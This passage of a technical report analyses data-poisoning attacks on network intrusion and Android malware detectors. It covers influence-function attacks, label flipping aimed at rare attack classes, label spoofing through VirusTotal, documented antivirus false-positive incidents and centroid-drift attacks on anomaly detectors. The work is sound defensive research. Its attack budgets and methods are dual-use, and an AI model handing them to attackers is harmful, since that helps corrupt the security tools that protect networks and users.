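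The sum of the records' separate influences can also be too small. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of records in the group, which is positive when both push the model the same way. On six combinations of dataset and model, this tracked the effect of retraining substantially better than the plain sum did. The paper doesn't cover poisoning, but its formula implies that records that raise a penalty by pushing the model the same way can together raise it by more than the sum of their separate influences. A defender who judges records one at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of a coordinated group.

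### Choosing the records to poison

An attacker has the opposite problem to the defender's: he wants to find the records with the most harmful effect. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, write this as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\max_{S_p} \; \text{Risk}(f_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_p \subseteq C, \;\; |S_p| \leq \eta |S_c|$$

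$$\text{where} \quad f_p = \arg\min_f \sum_{(x,y) \in S_c \cup S_p} \ell(f; x, y)$$

Here $S_c$ is the clean data, $S_p$ the poisoned records, $C$ the set of records the attacker can submit, and $\eta$ the attacker's budget. The attacker solves the upper-level problem, choosing records to maximise the detector's error rate on clean test data. The operator solves the lower-level problem by training as usual, minimising the penalty on all records, including the attacker's. The two levels are hard to separate because every change to $S_p$ produces a different detector.

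The influence function gives an approximate way through. The attacker replaces the error rate with a smooth penalty on the test records he cares about. If he then shifts the features of one poisoned record $z$ by a small amount $\delta$, the penalty on a test record $t$ changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(t,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\, \delta$$

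Influence functions estimate how a small change to the training data would affect the attacker's objective after the operator retrains the detector. The attacker makes a small change that improves his objective, retrains his own copy of the detector and calculates the estimate again. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and repeating these steps may lead to a local maximum rather than the best possible attack. Koh and Liang note that this method is mathematically equivalent to earlier poisoning attacks that other researchers derived without influence functions.

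"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" describes an attack on a neural network that tells dogs from fish, with only its last layer retrained on 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, the attack searched for invisible changes to the training images that would make the network misclassify that test image. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, and changing two was enough for 77%. Changing ten, or 0.6% of the training set, was enough for all but one. Ambiguous training images, such as one showing both a dog and a fish, worked best.

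Koh and Liang's setting favoured the attacker, who knew the model and the whole training set and could poison the data separately for each target. They expect the attack to be harder with more training examples. A network attacker also has less freedom with the records, because each flow has to describe traffic that could exist.

### What makes data easy to poison

Suya and colleagues ran four published attacks against linear classifiers on seven datasets. Each attacker knew the clean data and the training method, and could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones. The attacks mostly did about the same damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets.

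They explain the variation with three properties, which they measure along the direction $w$ that the clean classifier uses to separate the two classes:

- Separation is the distance between the averages of $w^\top x$ in the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of $w^\top x$ within the classes.
- Range is the difference between the largest and smallest $w^\top x$ among the records the attacker is able to submit.

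The results for a support vector machine were:

| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Points of error added | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
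| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

When classes overlap or vary a lot, many records lie close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary misclassifies them. A wide range of values lets the attacker submit extreme records, which shift the classifier just as the reading of 1,000 shifts the mean. Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. The filtered Enron data had the lowest error before the attack and the largest increase in error after it.

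Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage:

$$\text{Risk}(f_p) \leq L(f_c) + \eta\, \ell(\text{range})$$

Here $L(f_c)$ is the average penalty of the clean classifier $f_c$ on clean data, and $\ell(\text{range})$ is the largest penalty that a permitted record could add to it. Training picks the classifier with the smallest total penalty on clean and poisoned records together, so the poisoned classifier's total can't exceed that of $f_c$ on the same records. Good separation makes $L(f_c)$ small, and a narrow range limits $\ell(\text{range})$.

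The evidence from the datasets is weaker than the proof. Suya and colleagues describe it as a correlation and leave causes to future work. It covers only seven datasets, two of which are nearly the same. For Adult, the measures fit the increase in error only after excluding the test records that the clean classifier already got wrong. Their smaller experiments give stronger evidence about causes. When they varied one property of the digits 1 and 7 and held the other fixed, vulnerability changed gradually with it. When they filtered extreme records out of the Enron data, which narrows the range, the attacks added 25.6 points of error instead of 31.9.

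None of the seven datasets contains network traffic, but the same properties probably matter there. Byte counts and durations can span many orders of magnitude, which gives an attacker a very wide range of values to use. Taking base-10 logarithms helps, since it turns counts between 1 and a billion into numbers between 0 and 9. Hostile and benign traffic hardly overlap in the public datasets that Engelen and colleagues checked, which makes those datasets more like the digit data than the spam data. Poisoning experiments on them may therefore understate the damage the same budget would do on a real network.

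### Rare attacks

A detector can resist poisoning overall and still be very sensitive to its training data for one kind of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 contains 1,715,197 flows after removing duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. Only 36 of these are Infiltration, in which the attacker works from a machine inside the network, and only 11 are Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a flaw in its encryption software.

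Suppose that all flows of one attack look alike, that no other flows resemble them, and that the detector goes by the majority label among flows that look alike. An attacker can then hide the attack by adding enough copies of it labelled benign:

| Attack | Genuine flows | Copies needed | Share of all flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 11 | 12 | 0.0007% |
| Infiltration | 36 | 37 | 0.002% |
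| Web attacks | 104 | 105 | 0.006% |
| Botnet | 736 | 737 | 0.04% |
| Denial of service | 171,634 | 171,635 | 9.1% |

If he can change existing labels, six of the 11 Heartbleed flows are enough.

The influence function leads to the same conclusion. If a feature is present in only $m$ of $n$ records and is unrelated to the other features, the curvature for its weight under a squared penalty is $m/n$. The inverse, $n/m$, cancels the $1/n$ in the formula, so one record with the feature moves the weight by its error divided by $m$. With $m = 11$ and $n = 1.7$ million, each such record moves the weight by 1/11 of its error rather than 1/1.7 million, and collecting another million benign flows without the feature doesn't change that.

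These figures are calculated rather than measured. Zaro left Heartbleed and Infiltration out of his experiments because they have too few flows to evaluate separately. In a real detector, training examples of similar attacks might help identify a rare one and make its correct label harder to outvote. Having so few flows also makes the damage hard to notice, since a test set with 30% of the data would contain about three Heartbleed flows.

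Koh and Liang measured a comparable effect in hospital records. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 hospitals to predict who would be readmitted. Only 24 of the patients were children, and three of them were readmitted. When Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who weren't readmitted, or 0.1% of the training set, the model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The model's weights didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

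An operator can give rare records extra weight, for example to balance unequal sources. If each Heartbleed flow counts a thousand times, an attacker needs more than 11,000 copies labelled benign to hide the attack. But any harmless flow the attacker gets labelled as Heartbleed also counts a thousand times, which makes false alarms much easier to cause.

### Which models hold up

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of four kinds of detector on CICIoT2023 and two other datasets. They flipped labels, injected extreme values, made hostile records resemble benign ones, and added artificial outliers. The detectors were logistic regression, a deep neural network, and two tree ensembles: a random forest and gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

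Flipping labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. It affected logistic regression and the neural network more than the two tree ensembles. Making hostile records look benign badly degraded the two weaker models on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other datasets.

The way trees work is a plausible explanation. A tree only tests whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so an enormous value has no more effect than one just above it, much as with a median. The tree then classifies a record by the majority label among similar training records, and scattered false labels rarely change a majority. In logistic regression, by contrast, a training record's influence on the model grows with the size of its feature values.

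The study doesn't report what share of the data was poisoned, so we can use it to rank the models under crude corruption but not to estimate how many records an attacker would need to poison. The models also differed before any poisoning, with the random forest reaching 99.3% accuracy on clean CICIoT2023 data and logistic regression 83.9%. Even the forest's F1 was only 74.2%, which suggests that it already did poorly on some of the rarer attacks.

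The ranking may also fail for a different attack. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three models on 8,000 images of digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing. In one test they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the images. In another they planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to 5% of the images (400) and giving them all the same false label.

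| Model | Accuracy lost to wrong labels (digits, clothing) | Backdoor success (digits, clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.1 and 5.0 points | 98.6% and 96.7% |
| Support vector machine | 5.0 and 6.0 points | 99.6% and 99.3% |
| Random forest | 0.8 and 0.2 points | 100% and 99.2% |

The wrong labels hardly affected the random forest, yet it learned the backdoor about as well as the other models or better. This may be because scattered wrong labels are outnumbered by correct ones nearby, whereas almost no clean images contained the square. A model's robustness to random label errors is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to an attacker who can choose the poisoned records.

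Testing decision trees against well-chosen records is harder because trees have no gradients to follow. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) describe a way around this in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The attacker trains a surrogate, such as a neural network, on similar data, crafts poisoned records against it, and then uses them on the real target. They found that such attacks transfer best when the gradients of the surrogate and the target point in similar directions, and that simpler surrogates usually work better.

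A surrogate attack that succeeds against a random forest shows that the forest is vulnerable to an attacker with no access to its internals. If the attack fails, the forest may be robust, or the surrogate may have been a poor copy. Zaro dealt with this ambiguity in a study of evasion by also searching the trees directly for inputs that would get past them. A direct search for the best poisoned records would take far more computation, because the forest has to be retrained for each candidate set. The damage measured in any of these experiments is therefore a lower bound.

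### What insensitivity costs

An operator can't remove a detector's sensitivity to its training data, because the detector needs it to learn. Suppose a detector whose training involves no randomness calls an input benign when trained on one dataset and hostile when trained on another of the same size. If the records in the first dataset are replaced one at a time with those in the second, the verdict must flip at some replacement. So any such detector that can learn to flag an input has some training set on which changing a single record changes the verdict. The only exception is a detector whose verdicts never depend on its training data, which makes it useless. An operator can, however, influence how many records in his own training set must change before a verdict flips.

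Detectors need examples of new attacks. Zaro trained four models on data that left out one family of attacks and set each model to a false-positive rate of about 1%. On the families in the training data, all four caught at least 99.9% of the hostile flows. On the missing family, the random forest caught 76% on average, and the other three caught between 23% and 40%. An operator who finds a new attack on a network may have only a few flows to train the detector on, and a detector that is unaffected by a few poisoned records may also fail to learn from those few flows.

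The penalty for complicated rules, with its weight $\lambda$, shows the conflict in numbers. Suppose that one feature marks a new attack, and that the training data holds $m$ genuine examples labelled hostile and $k$ poisoned ones labelled benign. With a squared penalty, training gives the feature a weight of

$$w = \frac{m}{m + k + \lambda}$$

and the detector flags flows with the feature if $w$ is at least 0.5. The penalty has the same effect as $\lambda$ additional records labelled benign. With 11 genuine examples and no penalty, the attacker needs 12 poisoned records to hide the attack. With $\lambda = 5$ he needs only seven, and with $\lambda = 12$ the detector misses the attack without his help.

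The effect is reversed for an attacker who wants false alarms. To get a harmless feature flagged, he needs at least $m + \lambda$ records labelled hostile against $m$ genuine benign ones, so a larger $\lambda$ makes his task harder. Demontis and colleagues similarly found that stronger penalties on complexity made classifiers more robust to attacks meant to cause errors in general. The same setting could make a rare attack easier to hide, so a defender needs to test against each kind of poisoning separately.

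Differential privacy, which formally limits the effect of any one record on the trained model, has a similar drawback. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) describes it as closely related to robustness to poisoning, since both are forms of insensitivity to training data. The paper also reports that differential privacy lowers accuracy most for small groups, because models depend more on memorising individual records for those groups. In an intrusion dataset, the small groups are the rare attacks.

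Scarce examples may limit how much poisoning any detector can tolerate, whatever its design. Under the lethal dose conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, the number of poisoned records a training set of $N$ can tolerate is proportional to $N/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean records the most efficient learner needs to judge a given input correctly. If a detector needs at least one Heartbleed example, a random sample needs about $N/11$ records to be likely to include one. $N/n$ is then about 11, close to the number of copies that outvote the genuine flows.

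With more genuine examples of an attack, the detector gives the attack more weight, and an attacker needs more poisoned records to hide it. With $\lambda = 5$, going from 11 Heartbleed flows to 22 raises the weight from 0.69 to 0.81 and the number of poisoned records needed from seven to 18.

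## Corrupting the labels

To outnumber 11 genuine Heartbleed flows, an attacker must get 12 copies labelled benign. Outsiders often assign malware labels, so the attacker may not need access to the victim's systems.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Label flipping does little if the attacker picks records at random. Suppose that a share $h$ of the flows that look alike are hostile, and that the detector goes by the majority label among them. If he flips each label with probability $p$, the share labelled hostile becomes

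$$h' = (1-p)h + p(1-h) = p + (1-2p)h$$

As long as $p$ is below one half, $h'$ exceeds one half exactly when $h$ does. With enough data, even random errors in 20% of the labels don't change the detector's classifications.

If the attacker relabels a share $q$ of hostile flows as benign and changes no other labels, then $h' = (1-q)h$. The detector now misses flows with $h$ below $1/(2(1-q))$. At $q = 15\%$ this limit is 0.59, so the attacker hides only flows that were already hard to classify.

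An attacker can do more with the same number of label flips by choosing flows near the decision boundary. If 55 of 100 similar flows are labeled hostile, flipping six of those labels leaves the majority labeled benign, whereas it would take 51 flips if all 100 were labeled hostile.

Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, tried both approaches on KDD Cup 1999, an old dataset of simulated military network traffic. They flipped 20% of the training labels at random and, in a separate test, the labels of flows within a set distance of the boundary. The table gives each model's accuracy:

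| Model | No attack | Random flips | Flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% |
| Support vector machine | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Random forest | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

In Butt and colleagues' figures, only the random forest lost accuracy under the random label flips, although they describe the flips as damaging to every model. They ran each test once, so the gains among the other models may be due to chance.

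The flips near the boundary ruined two models by causing false alarms. The support vector machine flagged every flow, and logistic regression, judging by its precision and recall, flagged about 99% of benign traffic. Butt and colleagues don't state how many labels they flipped in this test, so the test doesn't show that chosen flips do more damage per label.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker who chooses which labels to flip so that each training step moves as far as possible from the direction the correct labels would give. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable in experiments on non-network data.

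*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers a network detector built on a quantum circuit, with 1,134 attack records in its training data. Relabelling 56 or 113 of them as benign (5% or 10%) had no measurable effect, and the detector still caught every attack in the test set. Relabelling 170 (15%) let 38.7% of attacks through, so an operator who tested only up to 10% would have wrongly judged the detector safe. Under the majority rule, such a jump would occur only if more than a third of the attacks were borderline cases, so this detector was probably more fragile than the rule implies.

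Flips aimed at a rare class are also hard to notice. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a classifier identified vehicles by their sound, and trucks made up about 3% of the data. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of all training labels but roughly a sixth of the trucks, made the classifier misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test records, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most $\beta$. The damage can also last, because some detectors store old examples, including any with flipped labels, and reuse them at every update, as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning* (2026) points out.

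### How antivirus engines vote

VirusTotal scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines and stores both the file and the results. If $v_i$ is 1 when engine $i$ flags the file and 0 when it doesn't, people who build malware datasets usually label the file malicious if

$$\sum_i v_i \geq t$$

The threshold $t$ varies from study to study. Common choices range from a handful of engines to 20.

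Voting works well if the engines make mistakes independently. If 62 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and do so independently, five or more will flag the same harmless file only about once in 2,500 files. But if four engines copy a fifth, five or more will flag at least one harmless file in 100. Copying also helps an attacker, who then has to fool one engine instead of five.

Antivirus engines do copy one another's detections. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research blog Securelist, describes an experiment that the Russian antivirus company presented in January 2010. The company created 20 harmless files, made its own product flag ten of them, and submitted all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days other companies were flagging those ten files too, with up to 14 companies flagging the same one. In an earlier test, a German computer magazine had Kaspersky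 flag one harmless file, and months later more than 20 engines flagged it.

The figure of 14 is a maximum. ESET, a rival of Kaspersky, objected in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky conceded in its post that some detections probably came from overcautious rules rather than copying. But the two companies later agreed in a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, that errors do spread from vendor to vendor.

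Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web found something similar. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had given a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of all products did a week later.

Shared engines are a more ordinary cause of some of the overlap. The testing organisation AV-Comparatives notes in *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* that many antivirus products run an engine bought from another company. If two products use the same engine, their matching labels may be wrongly counted as independent votes.

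### Making harmless apps look malicious

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) introduces AndroVenom, a poisoning attack on Android malware detectors. The attacker takes a harmless app, adds a tiny file that antivirus engines already detect as malicious, and submits the result to VirusTotal. The added file never runs, so the app stays harmless. The engines flag it anyway, because many of them search for known files or byte patterns without checking whether the app uses them. Anyone who later builds a training set from VirusTotal's results collects a harmless app labelled as malware. Lan and colleagues call this label spoofing.

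In a test of the labelling step on the real service, all 160 altered apps were flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. Unpacking and rebuilding an app could itself have raised suspicion, but no engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that were rebuilt and submitted without an added file, so the added file caused the detections. The engines' reports also assigned each altered app to the malware family that the added file came from, so the attacker can choose the family as well.

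An average of 13 votes is enough if a dataset's builders require five or ten, but most of these apps would have fallen short of a threshold of 20. That threshold would also exclude real malware that only a few engines recognise.

The detectors can't see the added file because they read other parts of the app. Lan and colleagues used three published ways of extracting features:

- Drebin lists an app's permissions, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains.
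- MaMaDroid records how often a call to one group of functions follows a call to another.
- MalScan maps which functions call which, and measures how central each one is.

All of this information comes from the app's code and its manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. The added file is in a folder meant for images, layouts and similar resources, which all three methods ignore. If $\phi(a)$ stands for the features of app $a$, $V(a)$ for its number of votes and $m$ for the added file, then

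$$\phi(a+m) = \phi(a) \quad \text{but} \quad V(a+m) \geq t > V(a)$$

The training set therefore contains a record with the features of a harmless app and the label of a malicious one. The attacker has flipped this label without access to any labels.

### The effect on the detectors

Lan and colleagues measured the damage on about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious. They trained on 80% of the apps, tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. To avoid contaminating VirusTotal, they simulated the poisoning by relabelling harmless apps in their own training data. Poisoning 1% of the training set meant relabelling 328 apps.

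The table gives recall at two fixed false-positive rates:

| Features and model | 0.1% false positives: clean | 1% poisoned | 1% false positives: clean | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 85.2% | 83.9% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
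| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that 1% poisoning can degrade performance by 15%, but the largest loss in these results is 11.6 points, for the neural network. That figure is uncertain, because the network's recall had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten splits. Each test set held roughly 4,000 harmless apps, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means misclassifying about four of them, and a few unusual apps can shift the threshold considerably. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no model lost more than two points.

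Poisoning a larger share of the training set seriously harmed some models. With 10% of the set poisoned, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell to 56.6% for the neural network and 74.6% for the support vector machine, but was still 94.1% for gradient boosting.

Recall falls because poisoning raises the scores of harmless apps. Keeping the false-positive rate fixed then requires a higher alert threshold, which lets more malware through. If the operator instead holds recall at 95%, the false-positive rate rises. At 10% poisoning, it rose from 2.1% to 11.1% for the neural network, from 1.7% to 6.0% for the support vector machine and from 0.6% to 1.4% for gradient boosting.

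### False alarms for one chosen app

An attacker can do much more with a few records if he only wants the detector to flag one particular app. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok. They created variants of its features, each with one small change, labelled them all malicious and added them to the training set. Five variants were enough in many settings, or 0.015% of some 33,000 training apps. This table gives the share of runs in which the detector flagged the real TikTok app:

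| Features and model | 5 variants, 1% false positives | 5 variants, 0.1% false positives | 100 variants, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Recall on other apps hardly changed at a false-positive rate of 1%, so ordinary tests would not reveal the attack. The poisoning probably works because few apps closely resemble TikTok, just as rare attacks are easy to hide because few samples resemble them.

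A stricter alert threshold helped some detectors resist the attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 variants didn't make the support vector machine flag TikTok, but at that threshold it missed about 40% of malware. TikTok was the only target, so other apps may be easier or harder to attack. Lan and colleagues created the variants as lists of features rather than as working apps.

They call this an integrity attack because it changes the verdict on a chosen input. By this report's definitions, it is a targeted availability attack, since it blocks legitimate software and lets no malware through.

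They tested only one defence, Deep k-NN, which compares each training record with its $k$ nearest neighbours and removes the record if its label doesn't fit theirs. They tried $k = 3$ and $k = 11$. Against untargeted poisoning at a 10% budget, the defence raised the neural network's recall by 20 points at a false-positive rate of 0.1% but lowered gradient boosting's by about as much. Against 100 TikTok variants, it made almost no difference at a false-positive rate of 1%, except that the neural network flagged TikTok more often.

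At 0.1%, the filter did stop the attack on some detectors. MalScan no longer flagged TikTok, but its recall fell from 62.6% to 15.2% with $k = 3$. The filter also cut recall from 66.8% to 18.5% when there was no attack, so it must have removed many useful records.

The variants probably survived because they were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same false label. If there were only five, each would have at most four others among its 11 nearest neighbours, so the filter might remove them if the remaining neighbours were labelled benign. Lan and colleagues tested the filter only against 100 variants.

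Lan and colleagues suggest three other remedies that deal with the cause, but they tested none of them. A detector could read the resource folder too, so that altered apps no longer look identical to the originals. A dataset's builders could look for apps with nearly the same features but conflicting labels. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could keep lists of the signatures on legitimate apps and treat altered copies separately.

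### What hiding malware would take

Lan and colleagues demonstrated an attack that causes false alarms. An integrity attack by the same route would be much harder, because the attacker would need malware that is labeled benign in the dataset. Adding a known malicious file can only increase the number of engines that flag a sample, and the attacker would need to reduce it. With 62 engines and a threshold of five, at least 58 engines must miss the file.

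The attacker also must not change the features the detector reads, or the false label will teach the detector nothing about the malware he wants to hide. He might still fool engines that recognise a file by some part the detector ignores, but not engines that examine the same code as the detector. If the benign apps come from Google Play, his malware also has to pass Google's checks.

Finally, the attacker needs enough of these mislabelled files to outnumber the correctly labelled ones. The dataset that Lan and colleagues used has 100 to 114 samples of each malware family, so he would need about as many mislabelled samples to fool a detector that follows the majority label. He would need far fewer for a new family with only a few known samples.

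### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers can hide hostile material more easily when ordinary users supply the labels. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and Google learns from these reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. *How data poisoning attacks corrupt machine learning models* (Constantin, 2021) quotes Bursztein's count of at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account comes from inside the company under attack, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. Bursztein describes them only as attempts, and in the quoted passage he doesn't say how much spam got through.

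The best-documented case of planted files happened at Microsoft, and two of its employees describe it in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files that contained fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

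The slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013) describe how the attacker inserted the fragments into the files' resource sections and submitted about 300 files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a sender's identity. Microsoft's system misclassified them as disguised malware and generated detection patterns from the legitimate programs' code. Other vendors passed the files on and flagged them too, and one of Microsoft's partners copied a faulty pattern. From late April, the attacker also sent about 2,000 junk files.

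Lan and colleagues believed they were the first to analyse this tactic, but Microsoft had described much the same trick in slides 12 years earlier, in 2013. In that earlier case, however, the false labels produced faulty detection patterns directly, and Microsoft didn't report any effect on a detector trained by machine learning.

It is still unknown who was behind such attacks. In August 2015, Reuters reported accusations by two former Kaspersky Lab employees (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They said the company had spent more than ten years tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. By their account, staff studied competitors' software, inserted malicious code into common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Eugene Kaspersky, a co-founder, ordered some of the attacks himself, partly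 because he thought smaller rivals were copying his product.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It acknowledged the 2010 experiment, which it had made public at the time, and said that it had been a victim itself. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that for several months in 2012 his company received altered copies of programs from the gaming service Steam and the internet companies Mail.ru and Tencent, and stored them as malware. When the real developers released updates, Kaspersky's products flagged them because they closely resembled the stored copies.

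Microsoft, Kaspersky, AVG and Avast all reported receiving such files, so it is well established that somebody planted them. The accusation against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous people who declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident.

Much less is known about a case in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. According to the copy of the entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program that rewrites code to turn one sample into many variants, and had submitted them to the platform within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compilation time. Some wouldn't run but still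 received the family's label. This is credible evidence that somebody flooded the platform. But the entry doesn't identify a detector that learned from the variants or include any measurement of damage, so it doesn't show that a poisoning attack succeeded.

Vendors have since become more cautious. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the waves of bad files stopped after the company set up filters and improved its engine. Security executives said that vendors had become less willing to accept one another's verdicts. VirusTotal also began to alert vendors whose products flag legitimate software, according to Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015). These alerts protect original programs better than altered copies, which are new files and so are not on any list of known software. The altered apps that Lan and colleagues uploaded years later still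 received 13 votes on average.

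## Shifting what an anomaly detector counts as normal

An anomaly detector learns without labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. But if the detector keeps learning from the traffic it monitors, the attacker can influence it by sending traffic. Each record he sends has to look normal enough for the detector to accept, and each accepted record slightly changes what the detector will accept next. After enough of these small changes, a real attack can pass as normal.

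### Dragging the centre

The centroid detector is the simplest detector of this kind. It treats each record as a point in space, computes the mean $c$ of $n$ training points, and flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from $c$ as anomalous.

Suppose the attacker wants to use an exploit that lies outside the ball. The detector would flag the exploit, so he first sends a harmless point on the edge of the ball, on the straight line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts this point and includes it in the mean. If $a$ is a step of length 1 in the direction of the exploit, the new mean is

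$$\frac{nc + (c + ra)}{n+1} = c + \frac{r}{n+1}\,a$$

The ball has moved by $r/(n+1)$, so the attacker can place his next point slightly further out. That point moves the ball by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ points the centre has moved $D$ radii, where

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

An attacker needs about $n(e^D - 1)$ points to move the centre by $D$ radii. This number grows exponentially with $D$ because each stored point reduces how far the next one can move the centre.

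A detector that keeps all its data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the network. To stay current, it can keep a fixed number of points and discard an old one whenever a new one arrives. If every new point has a weight of $1/n$, each of the attacker's points moves the centre by $r/n$, so he needs only $nD$ points to move it a distance of $rD$.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove both results. Their proof of the second covers a detector that in effect discards a copy of the current mean, and they show that it also holds on average when the detector discards a stored point at random. They expect much the same if the detector discards the oldest point, but the attack is then cheaper still. The attacker's first $n$ points replace genuine ones from around the original centre, so each moves the mean by more than $r/n$.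 With $n = 1{,}000$, and with no genuine traffic arriving in the meantime, moving the centre by three radii takes:

| What the detector discards | Points the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 19,000 |
| A random stored point | about 3,000 on average |
| The oldest point | about 1,700 |

Forgetting keeps the detector up to date, but it also makes the detector cheaper to poison.

A detector could instead discard the stored point closest to the new one, to preserve the variety of the stored data. When Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points, the number of points the attacker needed still grew only in proportion to the distance. With many features, the rule was even easier to exploit than discarding the mean.

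The choice of rule matters much less when the exploit is close to the ball. At 0.18 radii from the edge, the attacker needs about 197 points if the detector keeps every point and 180 if each new point has a fixed weight. Kloft and Laskov collected 2,950 harmless web requests at a German research institute, described them by the three-byte sequences they contained, and compared them with 20 kinds of real exploit. The exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball.

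They then attacked a detector that stored 250 requests and replaced the one nearest to each new request. At most about 88 replacements, 35% of the number stored, were enough to get any of the exploits accepted. The attacker had to send real requests, but the ideal point in the detector's feature space seldom corresponds to one. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of genuine requests, but this made the attacker's requests conspicuously long.

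### When genuine traffic pulls back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working network, genuine traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the traffic. Each of his points pulls the centre forward by one radius, divided by $n$. Each genuine point pulls it back by $D$ radii on average, also divided by $n$, because genuine traffic is still centred where it was at the start. The two forces balance when

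$$\nu \times 1 = (1-\nu) \times D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

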